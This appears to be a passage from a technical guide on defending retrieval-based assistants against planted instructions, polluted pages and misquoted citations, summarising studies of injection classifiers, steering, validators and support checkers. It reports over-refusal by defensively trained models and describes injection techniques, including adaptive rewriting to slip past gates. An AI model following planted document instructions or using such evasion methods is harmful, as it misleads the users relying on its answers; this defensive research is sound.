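Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, tested classifiers in a full RAG system in November 2026. They turned 1,000 Reddit threads into web pages and planted a harmless instruction in a copy of each. The nine places they used included visible text, hidden page elements, image descriptions and blocks of code. The system retrieved the page with the planted instruction for 986 questions, and they counted attacks only in those cases.

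The classifiers, or gates, were four small open models that answer fixed questions about a text. The best, Kev-4B, scored a randomly chosen attack passage higher than a randomly chosen non-attack passage 94% of the time when given the page's HTML, and 87% of the time when given plain text. Another, Von, did worse than chance.

Ghadamyari and Habibi compared Kev with the cleaning, normalisation and request for citations that Guo and Wei had used. Even in the undefended system, the model was told not to follow instructions in the documents.

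| Answering model | Cleaning, normalisation and citation request | Kev gate threshold | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | No gate | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | No gate | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.5 | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.35 | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 0.5 | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 0.35 | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | No gate | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | No gate | 21.7% |
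| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 0.35 | 21.6% |

On the larger model, the gate alone did as well as the other measures combined, but only at the stricter threshold of 0.35. At that threshold, it also dropped 27.4% of harmless pages containing instructions for human readers, which are common in documents like a letting company's handbook, compared with 2.2% at 0.5.

The defenses slightly reduced the share of ordinary questions that received a relevant answer. With no attack pages in the collection, the 8B model gave a relevant answer to 87.3% of questions without defenses, 85.6% with the combined measures and 86.2% with the gate added at 0.5. An answer counted as relevant if it addressed the question, even if it was incorrect. Agreement with the thread's top-voted reply stayed at about 50% throughout.

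Cleaning stopped every attack that relied on hidden page elements, but instructions in visible text, in code blocks or spelled with look-alike letters still worked almost as often as before. Normalisation made attacks that used invisible characters more successful. The characters had garbled the instruction so badly that it worked on only 1 of 109 pages, but it worked on 35 once normalisation removed them. Guo and Wei, however, had found that normalisation cut the success rate of such attacks from 23.2% to 7.8%, so a builder should check its effect on the model in use.

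Llama-3.3-70B, a large general model, made a stronger gate. Adding it to the combined measures reduced attack success to 0.4%, but it dropped 18.3% of the harmless instruction pages and cost about ten times as much as Kev. It also repeated the planted marker in 146 of its 1,529 replies about attack pages, so a model that screens hostile text is itself exposed to it.

The study's gate lets a passage through to the model if it has no score. A builder who copies the design should block unscored passages instead.

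A second experiment tested misleading pages with no planted instructions. When two-thirds of the candidate pages were AI-written clickbait, accuracy fell from 84% to 28%. Screening all the candidates before choosing the top ten restored it to 83%. Screening only the top ten left accuracy at 23%, because hardly any pages remained. Kev was good at recognising clickbait, but finding one wrong number in an otherwise sensible guide is a different problem.

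### Contracts and other text full of commands

Contracts are full of statements about what people must and must not do. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven classifiers on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones. They then inserted nine hostile instructions, one at a time, into 60 contracts from each collection.

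The table shows five of the classifiers and a simple search for five text patterns. False alarms are untouched contracts that the detector flagged at its default setting. For the classifiers, the last column uses a threshold that allows 1% false alarms.

| Detector | False alarms, private contracts | False alarms, public contracts | Attacks caught, public contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five text patterns | 0.3% | 0% | 22.2% |
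| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 1.0% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 31.3% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 31.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.5% | 2.0% |

The classifier with the most false alarms flagged 92.4% of the private contracts and all the public ones. The five patterns took almost no effort to write and compared well with most of the classifiers, although they missed more than three-quarters of the attacks.

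Legal language only partly explains the false alarms. Changing "must" to "shall" made almost no difference to most classifiers. Two flagged nearly any piece of contract text longer than about 20 tokens, regardless of its subject. Others recognised a hostile instruction by itself but missed it among ordinary clauses. None of the classifiers was useful against statements that a question had already been settled, which resemble the guide's claim that somebody has checked its wording.

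General models did much better. Heimann and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 screen each private contract and Claude Opus 4.8 review anything that Haiku flagged. Together they caught 90.0% of the attacks with no false alarms, for less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus throughout. Haiku alone flagged 80% of the contracts containing a harmless request to AI reviewers, but the pair flagged none. The tests excluded hidden text and plain false statements. Heimann and colleagues say that catching a false statement requires checking each answer against the text it cites.

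### Training or steering the model

Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in documents, but the model may then refuse harmless texts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two such training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on 61 harmless texts. Models trained with StruQ refused about 70% of texts containing words such as "ignore" or "override". Those trained with SecAlign refused 3.3–6.7% of general texts and 45–65% of texts about security.

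Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it reads, without changing its weights. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) compared runs in which a model followed a planted instruction with similar runs in which it did not. The average difference between them gives a direction in the model's internal activity. Russinovich kept a direction only if subtracting it made the model follow planted instructions less often. On four of the five models tested, adding the direction also made the model follow them more often.

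In use, the method replaces the vector *h* of every token in a tool's output, at a few chosen layers, with

*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ · (*h* − ασ*d*) / ‖*h* − ασ*d*‖

Here α sets the strength of the change and σ is the usual spread of the model's activity along *d*. The rest of the formula keeps the vector at its original length. The change applies to every token, so there is no detector for an attacker to evade.

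On AgentDojo, a set of simulated assistant tasks, steering reduced attack success from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% across the five models, which kept 93–100% of their normal performance. An attacker that kept revising its text was more successful. On gpt-oss-20b, it succeeded 17.5% of the time with steering and 67.3% without it.

Steering worked least well when the attacker changed only one value in the model's action, such as an account number. On gpt-oss-20b, trying up to 24 wordings per case defeated steering in 13 of 18 test cases. Changing 60 to 30 in an answer seems closer to this attack than to a takeover of the whole task, though Russinovich did not test cited answers. Steering also lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 10.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions that it read as tool output, and some of its web page summaries left out facts. The method needs access to the model's internals,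 so a company that rents a closed model can't add it.

### What a screened document can still do

Ghadamyari and Habibi had a model rewrite planted instructions up to eight times to get past Kev. Every rewritten page scored below 0.35, but the attacks then succeeded only 3.5% of the time. The instructions mostly stopped working once they no longer addressed an AI.

That is good news about commands, but even a perfect filter for instructions would let through plain false statements like those in Guo's experiment, which can affect the output without telling the model to do anything.

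Even for commands, a low attack success rate describes only the attacks tested. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, points out that benchmarks of known attacks can't show that no attack succeeds, and cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences, including marking. Dongol instead proves that, under stated assumptions, an assistant leaks nothing extra if a program outside the model withdraws the relevant tools before the model reads untrusted text. The proof doesn't cover whether the assistant's answers are true.

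Screening is still worth doing. The best combination at the 0.5 threshold cut successful attacks on the 8B model from 275 to 56 out of 986, which leaves far fewer bad answers for later checks to catch. But all these methods run before the model writes its answer, and the model can still misquote a lease that contains no hostile instructions. The company's code should therefore ignore whether the guide passed the screen when it decides whether to mark a quotation as exact.

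## Checking citations and quotations with ordinary code

An output validator is ordinary program code, outside the model, that tests an answer before anyone sees it. It compares characters without interpreting them, so it doesn't follow instructions planted in a document. If the assistant attributes a 30-day clause to the lease, the validator checks the lease for that wording, however official the guide sounded. But a validator can test only what a programmer can express as an exact rule.

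### The checks in order

Several published systems each supply part of a validator. Together they give this sequence:

1. Parse the answer into claims, identifiers and quotations. Reject it if it doesn't follow the required format.
2. Compare each identifier with the list of documents that the retriever returned for this question. Reject any that isn't on the list.
3. If the answer names an outside work, such as a statute or a research paper, look it up in a database.
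4. Search the cited document, and only that document, for each quotation.
5. Add an exactness label if step 4 found a match. Only code may add it.

Models often stray from the required citation format, which complicates parsing. *Verifiable by Construction* asked 14 models to put every quotation in a special marker together with its source's identifier. Claude Haiku 4.5 often put quotations straight into its sentences, GPT-4.1-mini tended to put its citations at the end, and GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes gave none. A parser that reads only the markers would never check the quotations Haiku left outside them. It should also search the rest of the text for quotation marks and anything shaped like an identifier, and treat whatever it can't match to a source as a failure.

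*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) gives the clearest published rule for step 2. It describes an assistant for photonics researchers with a closed-world citation policy: an answer may cite only passages in a table of evidence from the current session. The program gives every source a standard ID based on its DOI, ISBN or web address, and rejects any citation in the draft that does not match one of these IDs. It then produces a table linking each claim to its supporting passages, with their start and end positions, and releases the answer only if the checks succeed.

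In blind comparisons, specialists preferred this assistant to Google's NotebookLM and to a plain GPT model. The comparisons tested whole systems, so they don't show how much the citation policy contributed. The policy's table also can't prove that a passage supports the claim it is cited for.

At the letting company, the list of valid identifiers must come from the retriever's log. If the validator collected them from the model's input, it would treat a label a stranger typed into the guide as genuine.

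This check rarely finds anything when there is no attacker. In *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), six models answered veterinary questions from retrieved articles, and only 60 of their 12,653 citations had an identifier that didn't exist, 44 of them from Mistral Small 4. But the check takes almost no compute, and it should never block a correct identifier if the parser works.

### Looking up outside works

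A strict closed-world policy makes step 3 unnecessary. The letting company's assistant only needs to cite the retrieved documents, so its validator can reject an invented housing statute because it has no identifier. But assistants for lawyers and researchers may have to name works they didn't retrieve.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, built a program that searches for each reference in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two indexes of research publications. It compares the reference with each record it finds:

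score = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* is the overlap between the authors' surnames and *v* is the similarity of the journal or conference names. The year score *y* is 1 if the year is right, 0.5 if it is one year out and 0 otherwise. The program labels a reference as existing if it scores at least 0.85, as fabricated if it scores below 0.60 or has no candidate, and as unresolved otherwise.

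The researchers checked 100 of these labels by hand. Of the 32 references that the program had labelled as existing, 31 did exist, and 29 of the 33 labelled as fabricated were fabricated. Of the 35 unresolved references, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and the researchers couldn't settle the other 15. A system that releases unresolved references will therefore release many fabricated ones. But rejecting everything not labelled as existing would have blocked 6 of the 37 references that proved to be real. The sample had similar numbers from each group, so these proportions don't predict the rates in ordinary use.

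A reference also passes, with a score of 0.90, if its title, year and journal are right but half its authors are invented. Topaz and colleagues found that models often get the first author right and make up the rest. A system that displays references should therefore show the database's record instead of the model's version.

*CiteAudit* (2026) also uses a model to compare the reference with the search results, but under stricter rules. The title must match word for word. Another paper's bibliography doesn't count as evidence that a work exists, because invented references do get published and a search can then find them there.

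For American case law, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gives models one tool that looks up a citation in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and another that searches the opinion for the quoted words. Both are needed, because the first would miss errors like one that *Is this Citation on Point?* reproduces from a real court filing. The filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly, including the volume and page, but quoted a passage about lawyers' duty to supervise that does not appear in the opinion.

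### Finding the quotation

The simplest test for step 4 is to search the document for the quotation's exact characters. This rejects many accurate quotations, often because extracting text from a PDF can change it. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight models on questions about scientific papers. The software that extracted the papers' text had left hyphens where words broke across lines, put spaces in the middle of words, changed the quotation marks and merged pairs of letters such as "fi" into single characters.

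The program normalises the quotation and the paper, meaning it cleans up both in the same way, before comparing them. If it finds no match, it removes every space from both texts and compares them again. On a sample of 100 questions, the share of a model's quotations that it found in the paper ranged from 70.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 84.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Imran and Solanky decided against embedding similarity, which scores how close two texts are in meaning. An invented sentence on the right topic would pass that test, and the 30-day version of the tenant's clause very probably would too.

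*Verifiable by Construction* describes normalisation in more detail. Its program converts the text to a standard Unicode form and to lower case, straightens curly quotation marks, and turns every kind of dash into a hyphen. It reduces each run of spaces and line breaks to one space, and removes reference markers, bullets and table formatting. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the pieces on either side must appear in the source in the same order. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, only 44.8% matched character for character, and another 23.9% matched after normalisation. Normalisation made little difference for Claude Opus 5, because 99.5% of its quotations already matched exactly.

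Formatting can also make an exact search miss quotations. In *TenetBench* (2026), a model judged other models' answers and quoted the part of each answer that broke a professional rule. An exact search found 62.3% of its 1,343 quotations. Another 288 were missing only the symbols that mark formatting such as bold text and headings, and ignoring those symbols raises the share found to 83.8%. The judge had shortened or reordered a further 133, which a lenient checker could accept but shouldn't label as exact. The remaining 85 did not occur in the answer at all.

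Kartáč and colleagues asked their six models to give line numbers with every excerpt, then used these to check whether the excerpt appeared on those lines. They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort the excerpts that didn't match into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. Its labels matched a human's on 89% of a sample of 100.

| Model | Exact match on the cited lines | Same, allowing ellipses | Anywhere in the source, allowing ellipses | Wholly or partly fabricated |
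|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 95.6% | 96.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.4% | 86.9% | 90.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.5% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 82.1% | 89.4% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 14.5% |

GPT-5.4 often shortens its quotations, so a checker that can't handle ellipses would reject nearly a fifth of them. More seriously, about 23% of Mistral Small 4's excerpts were paraphrases in quotation marks, not counting the ones it made up. A validator should refuse to label a paraphrase as a quotation, even a faithful one that a vet might not mind.

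GPT-5.4's match rate was 46.9% in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, 83.4% in *ResearchQA* and 97.4% in *Verifiable by Construction*. Each paper had its own documents, instructions and matching rules, so none of these percentages will transfer directly to another system. The letting company would have to measure the rate on leases.

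### What tolerance lets through

Any loosening of the matching rules to accept accurate quotations can also let false ones through. Removing all spaces makes "not able" and "notable" identical, ignoring punctuation makes 1.5 and 15 identical, and one common Unicode setting turns 10² into 102. The ellipsis rule in *Verifiable by Construction* ignores any piece shorter than ten characters. That is reasonable for comparing models but unsafe in a validator, because a seven-character piece such as "30 days" would go unchecked. A validator should test every piece and mark the quotation as shortened, since the omitted text may include a "not".

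Similarity thresholds are riskier still. Many programs accept a quotation if it is, say, 95% the same as some passage in the source. A common measure is

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character changes ÷ length of the longer text)

The sentence in the lease, "The tenant must give 60 days' written notice", has 44 characters, counting spaces. Replacing "60" with "30" changes one of them, so the similarity is 1 − 1/44, or 97.7%. The false quotation therefore passes a 95% threshold, but an exact search of the lease finds no match.

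Raising the threshold doesn't help much. At 95%, a program accepts one change in every 20 characters. The excerpts in Kartáč and colleagues' study averaged 128 characters, so an excerpt of that length could contain six changes, and adding the word "not" with its space takes only four. Rejecting a quotation of that length for a single wrong digit would require a threshold above 99.2%, which would allow no changes at all.

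The score also can't separate harmless changes from harmful ones. If the assistant writes a curly apostrophe in "days'" where the lease has a straight one, that too changes one character in 44, so the similarity is again 97.7%. Normalisation handles this better because a programmer decides in advance which differences don't matter. It can accept either apostrophe and still reject the 3. The programmer should never ignore differences in letters, digits, decimal points or minus signs, although converting capitals to lower case is usually safe.

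A similarity search can still help find the passage that the model probably misquoted. The program can then show that passage in place of the model's version.

### Who sets the label

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a system in which models gather evidence about a claim and code then applies a set of rules that "no model can waive". The code drops invalid quotations and any assertion left without a valid one. A fixed rule then determines the verdict from the remaining findings. If the model's written explanation contradicts the verdict, the code records the contradiction and keeps the verdict.

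An exactness label can work in the same way. The assistant's required output format should have no field for the label, and the parser should discard any that the model adds. After a successful search, the program creates the label and stores the evidence for it, which includes the document's identifier and version, the match's start and end positions, and any tolerance applied. The label can distinguish between "exact wording", "exact apart from punctuation" and "shortened".

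Step 4 searches only the cited document because the altered clause may appear word for word in the guide.

### Letting code copy the text

A builder can avoid most of these matching problems with deterministic quoting, in which a program copies the passage that the model points to. Anthropic's citation feature works similarly. In the output that Willison printed, each citation contains the copied text, the document's number and the positions of the first and last characters (288 and 531 in his first example). With a line or two of code, a company that uses the feature can extract the text at those positions from its own copy of the document and compare it with the citation.

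Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, considered this approach for their own small models but chose generated quotations instead. They found that the passages Anthropic's feature inserted varied inconveniently in length and were tedious to check, since some were as long as a paragraph. A model that writes its own quotation can trim it to the words that matter, which helps the reader, but the quotation then has to be checked against the source.

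Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, measured how much bibliographic records improve when code copies them instead of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions, such as an author's surname with a topic and a year, and produce a full reference for each. In one version, the model searched DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and typed out the record itself. In another, it passed only the record's key to a program, which fetched the record from DBLP and wrote it to a file without showing it to the model. In a third, the model had only web search.

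| Outcome, average of three runs | Web search only | Model typed the record | Code copied the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reference | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Incomplete details | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |

Most of the remaining cases were papers that the model never found. When the model typed out DBLP's records, it omitted some details, often the DOI or page numbers, but invented none. With web search alone, it sometimes replaced unfamiliar details with plausible ones, and in one reference it changed the author's name from Ma'mon to Manal. Copying the records with code eliminated these omissions and substitutions but did not help with wrong papers, because the model still chose which record to copy.

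Other designs divide the work between model and code differently. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) proposes copy-constrained decoding, which restricts what the model can generate so that it reproduces a passage exactly. The program in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) assembles whole fact-checking articles from templates, with no model writing the body text. Text that a program adds around a quotation also needs support from the source. When the template added the name of a claim's reviewer to the cited sentence, a model checking the sentence against its source rejected it because the source didn't mention any reviewer.

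Copying is the better default for the letting company. A lease divides into clauses, so the passages would be short, and the tenant would always see the real wording. But the model could still write "30 days" in its own sentence above an exact copy of the 60-day clause.

Code can catch some of these contradictions. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* requires every figure in a numerical comparison to come with a quoted value and the period it refers to. The company could adopt a simpler rule that every number in a sentence must also appear in its supporting quotation. This would block an answer containing "30 days" if the quotation contained "60 days" instead. It would also block a correct answer that converts the 60 days into a calendar date, so the company might prefer to send such answers to a member of staff.

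### Asking a model for evidence

The validator sometimes needs help from a model, for example when a lease exists only as a scan that ordinary software reads badly. It is better to have the model transcribe the page and let code compare the transcript with the quotation than to ask the model whether the quotation matches the page.

The best support for this comes from *Beyond the Verdict* (Lee and Choi, 2026), in which models looked at screenshots of web pages, decided whether any text was meant to divert an assistant from its task, and drew a box around the text responsible. Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout had almost identical scores for detecting attacks (0.752 and 0.751 on a scale up to 1), but Qwen both flagged and correctly located 42.6% of the attacks, compared with 4.7% for Llama. Llama often gave the right verdict but drew the box around an unrelated part of the page.

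To test a box, Lee and Choi asked the same model to transcribe the text inside it, without showing it the words it had quoted earlier. Code then compared the transcription with those words. They report less bias towards "yes" with this method than when they asked the model for a yes-or-no judgement. When they redrew the boxes that failed the comparison, the share of accurate boxes rose from 25.3% to 49.0% for Gemma-4-31B and from 69.7% to 71.7% for GPT-5.6-luna. Nobody has shown the same gain for quotations from documents, but the reasoning seems to apply. A model that hasn't seen the 30-day quotation can't repeat it, although it can still misread the scan.

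A model's list of evidence can also be more informative than its verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the evidence for and against a claim and then ruled on it. When a model ruled one way on a claim with conflicting evidence, its own list usually included evidence for the other side. This was less common for two open-weight models, at 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 such rulings. Code that checked the lists for evidence on both sides would have detected the conflict in these cases.

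The fact-checking system with the fixed rules gives the verdict "conflicting" if valid findings remain on both sides, regardless of the model's own verdict. The same rule would show the tenant that her lease and the guide conflict.

Imran and Solanky had a similar experience with scores. They first asked a model to rate how well each system's answers were grounded in the paper, and it gave every system 5 out of 5. This is less surprising given that the model couldn't see the paper, but the scores still weren't useful. They dropped the rating and relied on the quotation search.

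### What code cannot see

The five kinds of damage to the tenant's answer fare very differently under these checks:

| What the tenant might read | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 days, citing a nonexistent [S7] | Step 2 rejects it |
| 30 days, citing the lease but quoting nothing | Passes, unless the company requires a quotation and compares the numbers |
| The altered clause, credited to the lease | Step 4 finds no match, so it gets no label |
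| A sentence claiming that the system checked the lease | Passes if the model wrote it as ordinary prose |
| The guide's sentence about 30 days, credited to the guide | Passes every step and receives the exactness label |

The result in the last row is not a fault in the program, but the company should say next to the label that the program checks only the wording, because a tenant could easily take "exact wording" to mean "correct".

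A text search also doesn't check the context of a quotation. It would find the 60-day sentence even if a heading limited it to tenants who leave early, or if a letter quoted it only to explain that it no longer applies. Showing the sentences before and after the quotation can help if somebody reads them.

A string search also can't determine whether a quotation supports the claim beside it, which takes a support check. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Claude Opus 5 supplied word-for-word quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Most of the rest had partial support. In one case, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start.

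Even a genuine, relevant clause may be out of date. Code can look up whether a newer document has replaced the lease, but only if somebody recorded the replacement. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models that checked whether cited documents were still in force. With a correct record of replacements, the models did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed some entries, the models caught markedly fewer of the affected documents than when they had only the texts, and they usually didn't mention the gap. If the tenant signed an amendment last year and nobody filed it with the lease, the program will match the quotation to the old clause and label it exact.

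## Checking whether the cited source supports the answer

To check support, a builder usually gives a second model, the checker, one claim from the answer and the text of the cited source. The checker labels the claim supported or unsupported, often with a reason.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, which cites a textbook page defining it as an infinite sum. The page is relevant because it is about Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim. They instruct the model to judge relevance and support separately. To judge support, the model looks in the source for the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates, and the claim fails if the source contradicts it or doesn't mention it. By this standard, "30 days" fails against the lease, which gives 60, and against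 the handbook, which doesn't mention notice periods.

### How well models judge support

Leung and colleagues had eight models judge 624 pairs of claims and citations from a long report on 25 subjects. They had altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date or pointing the citation at an irrelevant page. A human reviewer had approved the correct verdict for each pair.

The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the more obvious ones, such as claims that reversed the source's meaning. Most of their mistakes were rejections of citations that did support their claims. The rate of these false rejections ranged from 18.3% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. These rates are rough, because only about 115 of the pairs were supported.

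Of the eight models tested, the most expensive cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest. The models' F1 scores for support, which combine the share of supported citations a model accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences could be due to chance. A builder has little reason, then, to pay for the most expensive checker before trying a cheap one. But the test used a single report, and two of the models had helped produce the correct verdicts used for scoring.

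In that test, the checker received the cited page. In the June 2026 legal benchmark, *Who Checks the Citations?*, models had to find court opinions themselves and check excerpts from legal briefs against them. The researchers had planted errors, including invented cases, altered quotations and false statements of what a court decided.

| System | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
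| GPT-5, no search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

With search tools, GPT-5 found 83.2% of the citations that misrepresented a case and 95.2% of the altered quotations, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. About six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Real briefs contain far fewer errors than the test excerpts, so an even larger share of its flags would be false in practice.

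Some false alarms occurred because a case was missing from CourtListener, the free database the models searched. Of 132 correct citations that weren't found in CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 also reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, which explained over a third of the missed errors that the researchers examined. A checker therefore needs a third verdict for when it couldn't read the source or didn't finish. The letting company can avoid missing sources by keeping a copy of every document it retrieves.

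### False alarms when bad citations are rare

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied false alarms in a related task, where models judged whether a bibliographic reference was real and its details correct without reading the work itself. The rates below show how most of the alarms from a seemingly accurate checker can be false, though they don't measure how well models check whether a source supports an answer.

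The last column assumes that 2% of references are bad, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for papers submitted to a conference. It follows from the other two columns by Bayes' rule:

share of flags that are correct = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *d* is the share of bad references that the checker catches, *f* is the share of good references that it flags, and *p* is the share of all references that are bad.

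| Checker | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | Flags that are correct, if 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |

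Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches 90% of bad references, but most of its flags, nine in ten, would be false. Support checks have the same problem. Suppose the letting company's assistant produces 1,000 citations, of which 20 are misdirected, and its checker catches 18 of those but wrongly rejects 18% of the rest. The checker would reject 176 good citations along with the 18 misdirected ones, so fewer than one in ten rejections would be justified.

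Rewording the prompt can change these rates considerably. When Kim and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt on 150 references, the wording alone changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The ranking of the four models hardly changed, so a published comparison may help a builder choose a model but won't predict its false-alarm rate with a different prompt. The rates can also change when the builder changes nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of good references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, an increase Kim and colleagues attribute to changes in the hosted service.

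Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it catch more bad references, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Using ordinary code for the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to a model worked better. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this method caught 99.0% of bad references and flagged 3.7% of good ones. Those are best-case figures, because the researchers had developed the code alongside the benchmark. The letting company could similarly use code to check quotations and numbers against the cited source, then send a model only the cases the code can't resolve.

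### When the checker reads the hostile document

A checker that is given only the claim and the lease does not receive the guide. But it will if the answer cites the guide, or if the builder supplies all the documents so that the checker can look for a better source. Text that misled the first model may then mislead the checker too, and the stranger can also include text asking the checker for a favourable verdict.

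In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents in the collection that deep-research agents searched. The documents argued for a false conclusion but gave no instructions. The researchers then tested a second agent, running on the same model, as a checker. It went through the finished report claim by claim and searched the same collection, including the planted documents.

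Without a defence, DeerFlow, one of the agents, adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of its reports, depending on the model. The checker reduced this to 20–58%. Telling the first agent to verify its evidence reduced it to 37–57%, and using both measures gave 15–62%. On one model, Intern-S1-Pro, the combination did worse than either measure alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the checker may have found the planted documents again and accepted them as evidence.

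Giving the checker one claim and only the passage cited for it, taken from the company's stored copy, is therefore safer. The checker then judges a misdirected citation to the lease by the lease alone. If the answer cites the guide, the checker has to read the guide, but the stranger gains little by deceiving the checker, since the guide does contain the 30-day figure.

### The case against support checks

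Guo argues that support checks are inherently insufficient against citation laundering, in which planted text makes a model credit a wrong answer to a trusted document. The checker reads only the trusted document, but the planted text is in another one.

Guo's results don't support this. The check rejected 27 of the 31 laundered answers it examined. In principle it should reject them all, because by Guo's definition the trusted document contains no evidence for the wrong answer. In the lease example, the checker can reject the answer without finding the guide, because the figure in the lease is 60.

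The check was unusable because it also rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations (59%) when there was no attack. Many of these errors involved sentences that said only where information came from, which left the checker with no fact to look for. If the checker skipped such sentences, an attack could get past it by planting text that makes the model write one. A builder might prevent this by requiring each citation to accompany a factual claim and rejecting any answer that breaks this rule, though Guo didn't test that.

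The 59% may also be too high. Guo seems to have treated every citation from the unattacked runs as legitimate, but the answers apparently came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which got only 46% of the questions right and tended to choose citations by their label. Some of those 29 rejections were therefore probably correct. The false rejection rates of 18–47% in Leung and colleagues' test are a better guide because a person had reviewed the correct verdicts, although these rates are also high.

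Guo is right that a support check can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake. That matters to someone investigating an attack, but the tenant needs the bad citation blocked either way.

### Source deletion

Guo's alternative is to test which document the answer depended on. For the letting company's three documents, it would work as follows:

1. Generate an answer from all three documents and record which one it cites.
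2. Remove each document in turn and measure its influence, Δᵢ, as in Guo's test of what caused the wrong answers.
3. Subtract the influence of the cited document from the largest influence: gap = max Δᵢ − Δ(cited).
4. Flag the answer if the gap is above a threshold. Guo sets this in advance from answers produced without an attack, so that about 95% of them are at or below it.
5. If the answer is flagged, remove the most influential document and generate a new answer.

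Suppose the assistant answers "30 days" and cites the lease, and the influences are 0.3 for the lease, 0 for the handbook and 4.2 for the guide. The answer depended on the guide, so the gap between the guide's influence and the lease's is 3.9. The threshold on Qwen2.5-VL-3B was zero, so the system would flag this answer.

The table gives Guo's results for that model on 100 questions for each kind of planted text. False positives are given as a share of the answers that cited a source.

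| Planted text | Laundered answers caught | False positives | Laundering rate before | Laundering rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | 77% | 6.4% | 13% | 3% |
| Longer text without instructions | 46% | 15.2% | 13% | 7% |
| One false sentence | 33% | 11.4% | 6% | 4% |

The first two detection rates are based on 10 of 13 and 6 of 13 laundered answers, so they are very uncertain. The method did worse on the longer text without instructions because it can't flag answers whose cited document was also the most influential, as was the case for 7 of the 13. It caught the other 6. The support check rejected 11 of the same 13 answers, so it caught more laundering, but it also raised many more false alarms.

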